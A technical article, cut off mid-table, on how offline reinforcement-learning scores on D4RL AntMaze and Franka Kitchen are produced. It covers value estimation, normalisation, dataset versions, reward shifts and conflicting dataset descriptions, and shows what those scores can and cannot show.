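# D4RL AntMaze, Franka Kitchen and CALVIN: what offline reinforcement-learning results on them can and cannot show

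## Offline reinforcement learning and how a benchmark score is produced

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns to act so as to collect as much reward as it can. The agent usually learns by trial and error, adjusting its behaviour after observing the results of its actions. In offline reinforcement learning (offline RL), it learns only from a fixed dataset of recorded behaviour, without interacting with its environment during training. This is useful because trial and error is expensive with a robot and dangerous for a patient, while records of past behaviour often already exist.

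Researchers compare many offline RL methods on a few simulated tasks. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot finds its way through a maze. In Franka Kitchen, a robot arm operates a microwave, a kettle and other kitchen objects. Both belong to D4RL (Datasets for Deep Data-Driven Reinforcement Learning), a suite released in 2020. CALVIN, from 2021, is a separate benchmark in which a robot arm carries out instructions one after another. A method's result on any of these is usually reported as a single number, whose meaning depends on several definitions.

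### States, rewards and values

The standard model of the problem is the Markov decision process. It consists of sets of states and actions, a distribution of starting states, transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The Markov assumption is that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy, written π(a | s), maps what the agent observes to an action. Running a policy produces a trajectory, which is a sequence of states and actions. The return of a trajectory is the discounted sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ⋯.

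A value function estimates the return still to come. V(s) is the expected return from state s under a given policy. Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in s and following the policy afterwards. The two are tied together by the Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a step through the value of the next one:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (expected value of Q(s′, a′)), where a′ is the policy's action in s′.

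In a corridor of three cells, A, B and C, an agent can move left or right, and moving left from A leaves it in A. Entering C gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode; every other step gives 0. With γ = 0.9 and a policy that always moves right, Q(B, right) = 1 and Q(A, right) = 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Moving left from A delays the reward by one step, so Q(A, left) = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The reward is sparse, since the agent receives nothing until it reaches the goal, but moving right from A still has a higher value than moving left.

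A learning algorithm finds such values by working through transitions, each a record of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. For each transition, it computes the right-hand side of the Bellman equation from its current estimates and shifts Q(s, a) towards the result. Using estimates to improve other estimates in this way is called bootstrapping. In Q-learning, a′ is the action with the highest estimated value. Actor-critic methods train a second network, the policy, to choose high-value actions.

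### The trouble with actions nobody took

An agent trained offline can do much worse than the agent that collected its data, even though nothing in this procedure seems to require fresh trials. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) showed this for DDPG, a standard actor-critic algorithm, on a simulated hopping robot. The offline agent did much worse with each of three kinds of data: a million steps from a training run with a lot of random exploration, a million transitions from a trained expert, and the running experience of another DDPG agent that was learning at the same time. The third result is the most telling, because both agents used the same algorithm on identical data and differed only in that one of them was generating it.

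This can happen in the corridor if B has a third action, a jump, that ends the episode with no reward and appears in no recorded trajectory. The dataset holds no evidence about Q(B, jump), so the network's output for it is a by-product of fitting other actions. If that output is 5, Q-learning updates Q(A, right) to 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, when the true value is 0.9, and the resulting policy jumps at B. An online agent would try the jump, receive no reward, and lower its estimate, but an offline agent can't test it, so the error remains and spreads backwards to every state that leads to B.

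Value estimates for unfamiliar actions can be too high or too low. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that picking the action with the highest estimate favors those that are too high, which turns random error into persistent overestimation. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) add in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that only unfamiliar actions cause problems during training, because the algorithm evaluates Q only at states in the dataset. Unfamiliar states become a problem later, when the trained policy runs and reaches states unlike those in the data.

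In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, Kumar, Tucker and Fu (2019) traced the instability of existing methods to this accumulation of error. In one of their experiments, which Levine and colleagues reproduce, an actor-critic agent trained offline on a simulated running robot improved at first, then got sharply worse as training continued. More data generally did not reduce this decline, as it would have if the cause were ordinary overfitting. The score can therefore change a good deal depending on when a researcher stops training.

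One remedy is to keep the policy close to the data. Fujimoto and colleagues' own algorithm, BCQ, uses a generative model to propose actions that resemble the recorded ones and picks the one with the highest value. A simpler version, TD3+BC, adds an imitation term to the policy's training objective, and *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes it as the minimalist approach for that reason. In outline, such a policy maximises

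Q(s, π(s)) − α × (distance between π(s) and the recorded action),

where α sets the strength of the pull. The price is that a policy close to bad behaviour is itself bad. Levine and colleagues give a case where the pull does pure harm. If the recorded behaviour is uniformly random, every action is well represented and there is nothing to guard against, but a penalty on the difference between the two distributions still forces the learned policy to stay partly random. A constraint that only forbids actions absent from the data would avoid this.

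The other common remedy lowers the value of unfamiliar actions instead of constraining the policy. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) adds a penalty to the usual Bellman error. The penalty is α times the difference between the average Q-value of actions that the current estimates rate highly and the average Q-value of actions in the dataset. In the corridor, this pushes Q(B, jump) down from 5 and Q(B, right) up. The paper proves that with a large enough α, the policy's expected value under the learned Q-function is no higher than its true value, although individual actions may still be overrated. For simplicity, the proof assumes that every action has some probability in the recorded behaviour at every recorded state. The jump violates this assumption, so for unseen actions the support for the method comes more from experiments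 than from the theorem. α also has to be chosen well, because overestimates survive if it is too small and the agent avoids good actions along with bad ones if it is too large.

### Cloning and stitching

Behavioural cloning (BC) trains the policy by supervised learning to reproduce the recorded action in each state. It ignores reward and has no value function, so it cannot overestimate values. This makes it a natural baseline, because an offline RL method that cannot beat it has gained nothing from the reward.

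Cloning copies poor behaviour as faithfully as good, and its mistakes can compound. Levine and colleagues restate a known bound on these mistakes. Suppose the data give the correct action at every recorded state, and the cloned policy errs with probability ε on states like those. Over H steps, the best guarantee on its expected number of mistakes grows as H²ε, because one mistake can lead to unfamiliar states where the policy makes more. If the agent could visit states under its own policy and learn the correct actions there, the guarantee would grow only as Hε. With a thousand steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the two bounds are a thousand mistakes and one, ignoring constant factors. These are worst cases, and policies often make fewer mistakes on real tasks.

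Offline RL is supposed to add stitching to the filtering out of bad behaviour. Stitching means combining parts of different recorded trajectories into a route that no single trajectory contains. *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard illustration. If one trajectory runs from A to B and another from B to C, an agent that joins them can travel from A to C, though no trajectory in the data covers that route. The agent joins them by bootstrapping. It learns from the trajectory between B and C that B is valuable, and the update for the step into B passes that value back along the trajectory from A, which never earned any reward.

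With only these two trajectories, though, cloning might also get from A to C, since B has only one recorded continuation. The methods behave differently when the data also include departures from B towards dead ends. Cloning then copies the exits in proportion to how often they occur, while a value function can assign a higher value to the exit towards C. So success on a dataset without complete routes does not by itself prove that a method has used values to stitch.

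### Why Fu and colleagues built D4RL

Before 2020, most offline RL experiments used data from agents trained by online RL, often with training stopped partway. Tucker and Levine (2020), in *Tackling Open Challenges in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call this artificial because it requires the online training that offline RL is meant to replace. There was also evidence that tests on such data could not reveal differences between methods.

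In *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019) compared the components of several methods that keep the policy close to the data. For each of four simulated robots, they trained an agent partway, added varying amounts of noise to its actions, and recorded five datasets of a million transitions each. They then swapped the methods' components one at a time, tuning the learning rate and the strength of the constraint for each variant. Four measures of distance performed about equally well, and simple components did as well as elaborate ones, or nearly as well. They concluded that whether a method had suitable settings was perhaps the most important differentiator. The datasets did separate some methods, however. An actor-critic algorithm with no adjustment for offline learning worked on only one of the four robots, and cloning never beat the partly trained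 agent.

Fu and colleagues attribute this to a fault in the datasets, but it could equally mean that the elaborate components do little on any dataset. When Fu and colleagues ran existing methods on their new tasks, the gaps between methods widened, which supports their explanation. However, they mostly used default settings, whereas Wu and colleagues had tuned each variant, so some of the widening may come from settings that suited one method better than another.

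D4RL set out to cover properties that its authors expected in real applications:

| Property | Why it is difficult | D4RL domains with this label |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow or biased data | Few actions appear at each state, so value estimates can diverge | Gym-MuJoCo (simulated walking and running), Adroit (a robotic hand) |
| Undirected and multitask data | The behaviour did not aim at the test task, so the agent must reuse pieces of it | Maze2D, AntMaze, Franka Kitchen, CARLA (driving) |
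| Sparse reward | The agent must work out which earlier actions led to success | AntMaze, Adroit |
| Suboptimal data | Imitation alone reproduces mediocre behaviour | Gym-MuJoCo |
| Behaviour that the policy network cannot represent, or that depends on memory or hidden information | Methods that estimate the probabilities of recorded actions get them wrong | Maze2D, AntMaze, Adroit, Flow (traffic control), CARLA |
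| Realistic domains | Results should bear on applications | Adroit, Franka Kitchen, Flow, CARLA |

Fu and colleagues acknowledge that D4RL does little to cover highly random environments, such as financial markets, or the very large action spaces of recommender systems.

The benchmarks score policies in a simulator, which limits their realism. A policy learned offline will take actions that the data lack, so the recorded data cannot directly show how well it performs. Testing it on a real system is hard to standardise and out of reach for most researchers. Off-policy evaluation estimates a policy's return from data that a different policy collected, but Fu and colleagues judged it too unreliable. They cited a 2017 advertising competition in which, despite an enormous dataset, the estimates varied so much that the top entries were statistically indistinguishable from the baseline. With a simulator,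 anyone can run the policy and count the reward, but they can also tune a method on the test tasks. D4RL sets aside separate tasks for tuning to limit this.

### From dataset to score

Behavioural cloning on `kitchen-complete`, a Franka Kitchen dataset of 3,680 transitions from human demonstrations, illustrates how a score is produced. The file holds arrays of observations, actions and rewards, with markers for where episodes end. Fu and colleagues trained for 500,000 steps on their benchmarks, which for cloning means repeatedly adjusting the network to match the recorded actions. Training then stops and the policy runs in the simulator. The evaluator adds up the rewards in each episode, then averages these totals over episodes and over three seeds (separate training runs with different random choices) to get the raw score, which was 1.4 for cloning on this dataset.

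D4RL converts raw scores to a common scale:

normalised score = 100 × (score − random) / (expert − random)

"Random" is the average return over 100 episodes of an agent that picks actions uniformly at random. On the Gym-MuJoCo tasks, "expert" is the return of an agent trained online. On AntMaze and Franka Kitchen, which have no expert agent, it is an estimate of the maximum possible score. The published normalised score for cloning on `kitchen-complete` is 33.8, which fits a random score of 0 and a maximum of 4, since 33.8 per cent of 4 is 1.35. On the simplest AntMaze task, cloning has a raw score of 0.7 and a normalised score of 65.0, which fits a maximum of 1, allowing for rounding. An AntMaze score is therefore the percentage of episodes in which the robot reached the goal.

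The same score can mean different things on different D4RL tasks. On a running task, a score of 50 means that a policy performs halfway between random behaviour and one particular trained agent. A policy that outperforms that agent can score above 100, as conservative Q-learning did with 111.0 on one walking dataset. In the kitchen, 50 is half the maximum score, and a policy could get it by completing half the task in every episode or the whole task in half the episodes.

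The return in the formula also differs slightly from the one the agent learns to maximise. The documentation for the Farama Foundation's *D4RL* (2020) defines the formula's return as the undiscounted sum of an episode's rewards, whereas training normally discounts them. In the corridor, a policy that takes ten unnecessary steps before entering C therefore scores the same 1 as a policy that goes straight there.

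The label "D4RL" does not always refer to the same data. The Farama Foundation, which maintained the code, has stopped updating it and moved the work to a successor library, Minari. Minari's datasets follow the same principles as the originals, but the foundation notes that not all of them are identical to the originals. Scores from the two libraries can therefore be compared only after checking which data each method used.

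## AntMaze: the mazes, the data and the reward

AntMaze combines a robot that is hard to control with routes that take hundreds of steps, and the robot gets no reward until it reaches the goal. Researchers still use it as a standard test of learning from distant rewards. *Variance-Averse n-Step Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Long-Horizon Environments* (2026) calls it canonical for that purpose.

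### The robot and the mazes

The "Ant" is a simulated robot with a torso and four legs. Each leg has a hip joint and an ankle joint, and an action sets a torque between −1 and 1 for each of the eight joints. The Farama Foundation's *Ant Maze* documents the maintained version of the environment, in which the robot receives a new action 20 times a second. No action means "forward" or "left", so the policy has to make the robot walk and steer it at the same time.

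An observation in the original datasets has 29 numbers, which TensorFlow's dataset catalogue lists as 15 positions and 14 velocities. The positions are the torso's three coordinates, four numbers for its orientation and the eight joint angles. The velocities are those of the torso and joints. The policy must learn the maze's layout from recorded movements, because the observation includes the ant's location but no map or view of the walls. The goal's coordinates are stored separately from the observation, so a standard policy can learn its destination only through the rewards.

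The smallest maze, "umaze", is a single U-shaped corridor of seven grid cells. The medium and large mazes have branching corridors. *ViVa* (2025), a study of value functions learned from video, describes the task in these larger mazes as getting the Ant from the bottom left to the top right.

### How Fu and colleagues made the data

Fu and colleagues divided the work between a planner that knew the maze and a policy that knew how to walk:

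1. The script chooses a start and a goal.
2. The planner treats the maze as a grid and works out a chain of waypoints from one to the other. The Farama Foundation's *PointMaze D4RL dataset* explains that it does this by Q-value iteration, which applies Bellman updates to the grid cells until their values settle.
3. The walking policy, which Fu and colleagues had already trained to reach targets, receives the next waypoint and outputs the eight torques.
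4. When the Ant comes close enough to the waypoint, the controller switches to the next one, and so on to the goal.

D4RL's *Dataset Reproducibility Guide* supplies one walking policy for all three mazes, so differences between the datasets should come from the walls, starts and goals.

The waypoints make the recorded behaviour depend on history. Once the Ant touches a waypoint's zone, the controller steers it toward the next waypoint, even if it then slips back out. An Ant in the same place and posture that has not yet touched the zone is still steered toward the current waypoint, so it can receive different torques. The same thing happens at a junction when two episodes have different goals. The 29 numbers include neither the waypoint nor the goal, so the data look inconsistent to a learner. A cloned policy that outputs one action per state may average the two actions and fail to steer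 properly toward either target. A value function is less affected, because the result of a torque does not depend on why the controller chose it.

Few methods could solve the larger mazes in 2020, so Fu and colleagues checked that a solution was possible. They plotted the trajectories and found that the Ant had passed through every corridor several times. They also noted that most methods could solve Maze2D, where a ball follows routes from the same planner. This is reasonable evidence that the data contain the necessary pieces of a route, though researchers disagree about how much stitching the tasks require.

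### Six datasets and their versions

Each dataset contains a million steps. The starts and goals below come from Fu and colleagues, and the episode counts from TensorFlow.

| Dataset | Start | Goal | Episodes in v0 | Episodes in v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `umaze` | Fixed | One specific location | 10,154 | 10,154 |
| `umaze-diverse` | Random | Random | 1,154 | 1,036 |
| `medium-play` | From a hand-picked set | From another hand-picked set | 10,695 | 10,768 |
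| `medium-diverse` | Random | Random | 2,924 | 2,959 |
| `large-play` | From a hand-picked set | From another hand-picked set | 13,458 | 13,517 |
| `large-diverse` | Random | Random | 7,141 | 7,189 |

"Play" data are not human play. The same controller produced them, and the hand-picked goals need not include the one used for testing.

The datasets differ far more in their number of episodes than in their amount of data. In v2, the average episode has about 74 steps in `large-play` and 965 in `umaze-diverse`. This affects methods that select or weight whole episodes by their return, because files of equal size can contain very different numbers and lengths of episodes.

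Most recent papers use v2, but what changed from v0 is poorly documented. TensorFlow's release note records only that the v2 datasets were added. The Farama Foundation's copy of the D4RL documentation describes some v2 fixes, but they concern the walking and running datasets. Episode counts give a rough idea of the size of the change. `umaze` has the same number of episodes in both versions, `umaze-diverse` has 10 per cent fewer in v2, and the other four differ by at most a little over 1 per cent. The contents may differ more than the counts, so it is safer not to mix v0 and v2 scores in one comparison.

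### One fixed destination

The original simulator tests a policy on a single goal per maze, even when the goals in the data vary. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) calls this a critical bug. According to the paper, the goal in the datasets is meant to be random in each episode, so the best policy based on the data would sweep quickly through all the candidate locations, whereas the best policy in the simulator walks straight to the one fixed goal.

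In the paper's modified simulator, which draws a random goal for each episode, scores fell sharply. The score of implicit Q-learning (IQL), a widely used offline method, fell from 62.0 to 1.5 on `medium-play` and from 59.8 to 14.5 on `large-play`. The score for cloning only the top tenth of trajectories by return fell from 48.7 to 10.5 on `medium-play`.

The paper presents this as evidence that current algorithms struggle once the bug is fixed. But the standard observation omits the goal, so a policy that receives only this observation cannot know where to go in each episode. A policy that has learned the direct route to one place should fail when the goal moves. The drop therefore reflects the change of task more than the quality of the algorithms. The fixed goal also may not have been a mistake, because Fu and colleagues' own description of the play data refers to "the goal at evaluation"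 in the singular. Either way, an ordinary AntMaze score measures how well a policy reaches one destination, and testing on several goals needs a different protocol.

### The reward and the success rate

The reward is 1 when the Ant's torso comes within 0.5 metres of the goal and 0 otherwise. *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (2022) gives the same threshold and describes its reward as identical to D4RL's. In the maintained version, the simulator moves the goal at random by up to 0.25 metres along each axis. The goal is therefore at most 0.35 metres from the centre of its cell, so an Ant that reaches the centre always succeeds, even without seeing the exact goal.

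An episode ends when the Ant reaches the goal or runs out of time. The limit is 700 steps in the U-shaped maze and 1,000 in the other two, or 35 and 50 seconds at 20 steps a second. Because the episode stops at the first reward, its return is either 0 or 1, so the score is a success rate. In the regenerated datasets, episodes continue after the Ant reaches the goal and it keeps collecting rewards, so their returns are not limited to 0 or 1.

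As in the corridor, speed has no effect on the score as long as the Ant arrives in time. Near misses count for nothing.

Falls affect the score only by preventing success, so an Ant that flips near the start and one that walks steadily into a dead end both score 0. In the regenerated data for the U-shaped maze, failures happen because the Ant flips over and cannot get up, according to the Farama Foundation's *umaze v1*. A new method that raises the score from 60 to 80 may have learned better routes or just better balance, and the success rate alone can't show which. Papers that use AntMaze as evidence of long-range planning would need to report why the remaining episodes failed.

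AntMaze also lacks random dynamics. The start and goal can vary slightly, but the same action in the same simulated state has the same result. AntMaze therefore does not test for a problem that could arise in a more random environment, where a method that copies the best recorded episodes might copy actions that succeeded only by luck.

Successes can also be scarce in the data. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) reports that the recorded behaviour has an average score of 1.0 on `umaze-diverse` and above 10 on the other five datasets. If the 1.0 is an average over the 1,036 v2 episodes in TensorFlow's count, about ten of them earned a reward.

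### Rewards hundreds of steps away

Speed does matter in training, where most methods discount later rewards. A reward of 1 that lies n steps ahead has a present value of γⁿ. Over the distances in these mazes, that can be very small:

| Discount factor | Value 400 steps away | Value 350 steps away | Gain from being one step closer, at 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.00018 |
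| 0.999 | 0.670 | 0.705 | 0.00067 |

With a discount of 0.99, an action that saves the Ant 50 steps far from the goal raises the value by only 0.012. The value network has to represent such small differences while also fitting states near the goal, whose values are close to 1. Training usually minimises squared error, which makes this harder. An output of 0 for a state worth 0.018 misses all of that state's value, but the penalty is the same as for an output of 0.982 instead of 1 next to the goal. The network can therefore fit the data well on average and still be no help in choosing actions in the far half of the maze.

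A higher discount factor helps far from the goal, and *ViVa* uses 0.999 for its AntMaze value function. However, this makes the value function flatter near the goal, where one step changes the value by about 0.001, instead of 0.01 with a factor of 0.99. Values differ more between neighbouring steps with the higher factor only beyond about 255 steps from the goal.

In one-step bootstrapping, each Bellman update carries value back by one transition, so information about a reward 400 steps away needs a chain of 400 updates to reach the start, and each can add error. An n-step method adds up n recorded rewards before it uses an estimate, which cuts the chain to 40 updates when n is 10. However, those ten steps include whatever the recorded controller did, such as a detour to another goal. *Variance-Averse n-Step Offline Reinforcement Learning* treats the resulting variation in returns as a main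 difficulty of AntMaze.

### Subtracting 1 from every reward

Many methods subtract 1 from every AntMaze reward before training, so that the reward is 0 for the step that reaches the goal and −1 for every other step. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* does this, following LEQ, an earlier method that learns a model of the environment.

The change leaves the best policy as it was. Suppose the Ant reaches the goal on step T. Its original discounted return is G = γ^(T−1), and the new return is

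G′ = −(1 + γ + ⋯ + γ^(T−2)) = (G − 1) / (1 − γ).

If the Ant never arrives, G is 0 and the same formula gives −1/(1 − γ), which is −100 for a discount of 0.99. The formula subtracts 1 from the old return and multiplies the result by a positive constant, so a policy with a higher expected return than another before the change also has a higher one afterwards, even if arrival times are random.

This proof requires that reaching the goal is the only true ending. If a fall also ended the episode, an Ant 400 steps from the goal would learn to fall at once, for a return of −1, instead of walking to the goal for a discounted return of −98. The same problem can arise if code treats a time-out as a true ending. D4RL marks the two separately, and Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues (2026) warn in *Minari* that confusing them biases the value estimates. With the original reward, this error gives the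 last state before the time-out a value of 0, which is nearly right when the goal is far away. After the subtraction, the same state has a value of −1 and looks almost as good as the goal.

Even when the code is correct, a network may learn something different from the shifted reward than from the original. One reason is that, with a discount of 0.99, the formula multiplies every difference in value by 100. IQL trains its policy by copying recorded actions, with a weight that grows exponentially with how much better than usual each action seems. An action that saves ten steps when the goal is 400 steps away adds 0.0019 to the original value and 0.19 to the shifted one. If the method multiplies this advantage by 10 before taking the exponential, the action gets 2 per cent more weight than an average one under the original reward, and nearly seven times as much under the shifted reward. Raising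 the multiplier could have the same effect, so the subtraction partly acts as a change of settings.

The shift also changes what a new network's initial values mean. These are usually near 0, which is the value of never reaching the goal under the original reward but of reaching it immediately under the shifted one, so untested actions start out looking excellent. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022) studied this effect in agents that could explore. On a running task with sparse rewards, a negative shift sped up learning and a positive one slowed it down. An offline agent cannot test the actions that look excellent, so a negative shift could worsen the overestimation of actions missing from the data and leave more for the method's safeguards to correct.

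Other papers change the reward differently. *RORL* (2022) replaces 0 and 1 with 0.001 and 10, and mentions earlier work that used −2 and 2. For any change that multiplies the reward by a and then adds b, the new return is

G′ = b / (1 − γ) + [a − bγ / (1 − γ)] × G,

so the order of policies stays the same only if the expression in square brackets is positive. At a discount of 0.99, it is 100 for the usual subtraction, 202 for −2 and 2, and about 9.9 for *RORL*.

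*Reinformer* (2024), which trains a sequence model to aim for high returns, comes much closer to the limit. It multiplied the reward by 100 and added 1, because training on `umaze-diverse` otherwise produced invalid numbers. At a discount of 0.99 the expression is then exactly 1, and at 0.999 it is negative, so never arriving would be the best outcome. Without discounting, a failed episode of 700 steps would earn 700, and a success after 300 steps only 400. On `umaze-diverse`, *Reinformer* had no usable score without the added 1 and reached 65.8 with it, measured as the best score during training. On the three other datasets where it compared the two versions, adding 1 made little difference relative to the spread of the results. Adding a constant that contains no information about the maze removed the invalid numbers, so a comparison between AntMaze methods needs to state which reward each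 one trained on.

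## Franka Kitchen: demonstrations, subtasks and the reward for each

An AntMaze episode ends with its first reward, so the robot either succeeds or fails. In Franka Kitchen, a robot arm has four household tasks to do in each episode and earns a point for each one it finishes. This partial credit makes rewards less rare, but very different behaviour can produce the same average score.

### The kitchen and the arm

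*Relay Policy Learning* (Gupta, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) introduced the kitchen to test a method that first imitates people and then improves by trial and error. The kitchen is simulated in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and contains a microwave, a kettle, a light switch, four burners with knobs, two hinged cabinets and a cabinet with a sliding door. The robot is a Franka arm with nine joints, counting the two fingers of its gripper. Each action sets a velocity for every joint, so the policy has to learn how to reach for a handle and pull it.

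D4RL's version of the environment gives the policy 60 numbers at each step. *DIA* (Sohal, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists nine positions for the arm's joints, 21 for the objects and 30 numbers that encode the goal. The policy can therefore observe its goal, unlike a standard AntMaze policy, but the goal stays the same throughout a dataset. The version that the Farama Foundation now maintains gives the policy 59 numbers, which include velocities and leave out the goal, so a policy trained for one version can't run in the other without changes.

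Every episode starts from the same physical state, with the doors closed, the burners and light off, and the kettle on the bottom left burner. According to Sohal and colleagues, the original environment varies only the sensor noise, which shifts each joint and object reading by at most 0.01. A policy can therefore score highly by learning one routine for one arrangement of objects, and its score does not show whether it would work with the kettle in a different place.

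### What people recorded

Gupta and colleagues collected 400 sequences from people who controlled the simulated arm through a virtual-reality system. They call the recordings "play" because the people were not working towards the tasks the robot would later face, although each sequence involves four objects in turn. The "play" data in AntMaze are scripted.

The demonstrations follow many different task sequences, but each begins with one of only three subtasks. *CEIP* (2022), a paper on learning from demonstrations, reports 33 different task sequences in the 136,950 transitions that D4RL also uses. *Causal Action Influence Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2024) found that 60 per cent of trajectories start with the microwave, 30 per cent with the kettle and 10 per cent with the bottom burner. None starts with the light switch or a cabinet, so a policy that does has to go beyond the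 demonstrated sequences.

D4RL includes three datasets of these recordings, which Fu and colleagues took from Gupta and colleagues. In `complete`, the person performs the four target subtasks in order. The other two contain undirected data, in which some subtasks are unrelated to the target. The last column below gives Sohal and colleagues' counts.

| Dataset | Transitions in D4RL | Target subtasks | Demonstrations that complete all four |
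|---|---|---|---|
| `complete` | 3,680 | Microwave, kettle, light switch, slide cabinet | 17 of 17 |
| `partial` | 136,950 | Microwave, kettle, light switch, slide cabinet | 17 of 551 |
| `mixed` | 136,950 | Microwave, kettle, bottom burner, light switch | None of about 550 |

The `partial` and `mixed` datasets use the same recordings and differ only in the fourth target, which is the slide cabinet in `partial` and the bottom burner in `mixed`. Some recordings complete all four targets in `partial`, but none do in `mixed`. Fu and colleagues use this difference as a test, because an imitation method could succeed on `partial` by picking out the right demonstrations, while on `mixed` an agent has to assemble the task from parts of different recordings.

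### Conflicting descriptions of partial and mixed

Published descriptions disagree about which dataset contains complete solutions. Fu and colleagues wrote that some `partial` trajectories solve the whole task and that no `mixed` trajectory does. The Farama Foundation's *Kitchen*, an older page of documentation for the Minari library, gives the same description. Younis and colleagues reversed the two in their November 2026 paper on Minari, writing that no `partial` trajectory completes all four subtasks.

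The data support Fu and colleagues' description. In `partial`, Sohal and colleagues counted 17 demonstrations that complete all four targets, 215 that complete three and 237 that complete two. In `mixed`, 233 complete three and none completes four. Their copy has only about 123,000 of the original 136,950 transitions, but even one complete demonstration in `partial` refutes the reversed description. The missing tenth could include a complete demonstration in `mixed`, but Fu and colleagues rule this out for the original data, and Rodrigo de Lazcano, in *Mixed*, rules it out for Minari's regenerated version. Younis and colleagues present their description as following D4RL, so they probably swapped the names.

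Sources also disagree about the targets. Younis and colleagues list the slide cabinet as a target in all three datasets, as does the older Minari page. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL As Online* (2025) swaps the lists for `complete` and `mixed`. The settings stored with Minari's data are better evidence, because the software uses them to rebuild the environment. They specify the bottom burner for `mixed`, while the `partial` settings, which de Lazcano documents in *Partial*, specify the slide cabinet. Sohal and colleagues' counts also rule out a shared list, because `partial` and `mixed` contain the same recordings but different numbers of complete demonstrations.

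Training and testing on different subtask lists can spoil an experiment. *A Simple Solution for Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples with Possibly* (2023) reports that SMODICE, an earlier imitation method, was trained on an expert demonstration from `complete` but tested in the `mixed` environment. The expert opens the slide cabinet, which earns no reward in `mixed`, and never turns on the bottom burner, which is a target there. An agent that copied this expert perfectly would have completed three of the four targets, for a score of 75. The observations also differed, because D4RL sets the goal entries of non-target objects to zero.

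### How a subtask earns its point

At each step, the environment computes the Euclidean distance between each unfinished target object's position and its goal position, and counts the subtask as complete if the distance is below 0.3. The distance is computed over all the numbers that describe the object, which can be metres, angles or, for the kettle, a mixture of position and orientation.

Using a single threshold for such different quantities is stricter for some objects than for others. The Farama Foundation's *Franka Kitchen* gives the slide cabinet's goal as 0.37 metres, so a door that starts at 0 counts as open after 7 centimetres, about a fifth of the way. The bottom burner's knob must turn about two-thirds of the way to its goal, and the hinged cabinet door almost four-fifths. On this measure, the fourth subtask in `partial` is more lenient than the fourth in `mixed`, though reaching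 the handle or knob may be the harder part of both.

By default, the maintained environment gives one point for each newly completed subtask and then removes that subtask from the list. The episode ends when the list is empty or after 280 steps. Sohal and colleagues give the same step limit for D4RL's version, where the return equals the number of subtasks solved. *Accelerating Robotic Reinforcement Learning via Parameterized Action Primitives* (2021) also describes one reward per subtask and a maximum return of 4.

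The order of the subtasks does not matter under this rule. *Causal Action Influence Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation* describes the standard task as a single fixed sequence, but only the demonstrations in `complete` follow one, and the scoring does not require it. Some experiments, including one in *CEIP*, use a variant that enforces an order, so their results are for a different task.

The reward also does not depend on how the arm moves an object, so pushing the kettle into place with an elbow earns the same point as lifting it by the handle. If the arm opens the microwave and later knocks it shut, the policy keeps the point, so the four objects never have to be in their goal positions at the same time.

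Because credit for a subtask is permanent, the reward depends on history. Reopening the microwave earns nothing, even if the kitchen looks exactly as it did before the first opening. The observation does not record which subtasks have already earned points, so the reward is not strictly a function of the observation and action, although the standard model assumes it is. This should rarely matter, since an object usually stays where the arm leaves it.

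Operating an object that is not a target carries no penalty, but it takes time. The demonstrations in `complete` last about 194 steps on average, or 48 steps per subtask. At that pace, a policy can complete one irrelevant subtask and still finish within 280 steps, but not two. A policy that operates objects competently can therefore score low on `partial` or `mixed` because it copies too many irrelevant subtasks from the demonstrations.

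Each completed subtask adds 25 points to the normalised score. By Sohal and colleagues' counts, the average demonstration in `partial` completes 2.3 targets, for a score of about 58. In `mixed`, even the best demonstrations complete only three, for a score of 75, so a policy that averages more than 75 there must complete all four targets in some episodes.

### Rewards in the data and rewards in the test

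A method learns from the rewards stored in its dataset, which need not follow the rule used for scoring. The rewards in Minari's three regenerated datasets differ from the standard rule because De Lazcano created them with the environment set not to remove completed subtasks from the list or end episodes early. The environment's reward at each step is the number of listed subtasks that are complete, so a finished subtask that stays on the list earns another point at every step while the object remains near its goal.

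The return then depends on how long objects have been in place, as well as how many. This can reverse the ranking of two policies. Suppose an episode lasts 450 steps, the limit in Minari's `partial` and `mixed`. One policy opens the microwave at step 50 and does nothing more, collecting 401 points. Another completes its four subtasks at steps 350, 375, 400 and 425, and collects 254. If the standard rule were applied to the same episodes, without a 280-step limit, their returns would be 1 and 4.

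The stored rule also changes the size of the values a network has to learn. With a discount factor of 0.99 and 400 steps left, completing a subtask now is worth 1 under the standard rule and about 98 if the point is given at every step. As with the shifted AntMaze reward, the two rules may need different settings.

The same problem affects evaluation, because Minari by default rebuilds the test environment with the settings used to create the data. Raw returns from that environment are not on the 0-to-4 scale. A researcher has to switch both features back on and restore the 280-step limit to get a comparable score. Younis and colleagues published no Kitchen scores that could serve as a reference.

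The simulator's code determines only the rewards that a policy earns in the test, so the rewards stored in D4RL's original files need a separate check. Summing the stored rewards in each episode is enough, because any total above 4 would show that they count the same subtask more than once. The result matters most for methods that select or weight demonstrations by their return, since repeated rewards would favour demonstrations that finish some subtasks early over those that finish all four.

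### Two policies that both score 50

Suppose policy A opens the microwave and moves the kettle in every episode, then gets stuck. Policy B completes all four subtasks in half of its episodes and none in the others. Both complete two subtasks on average:

| Share of episodes with | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
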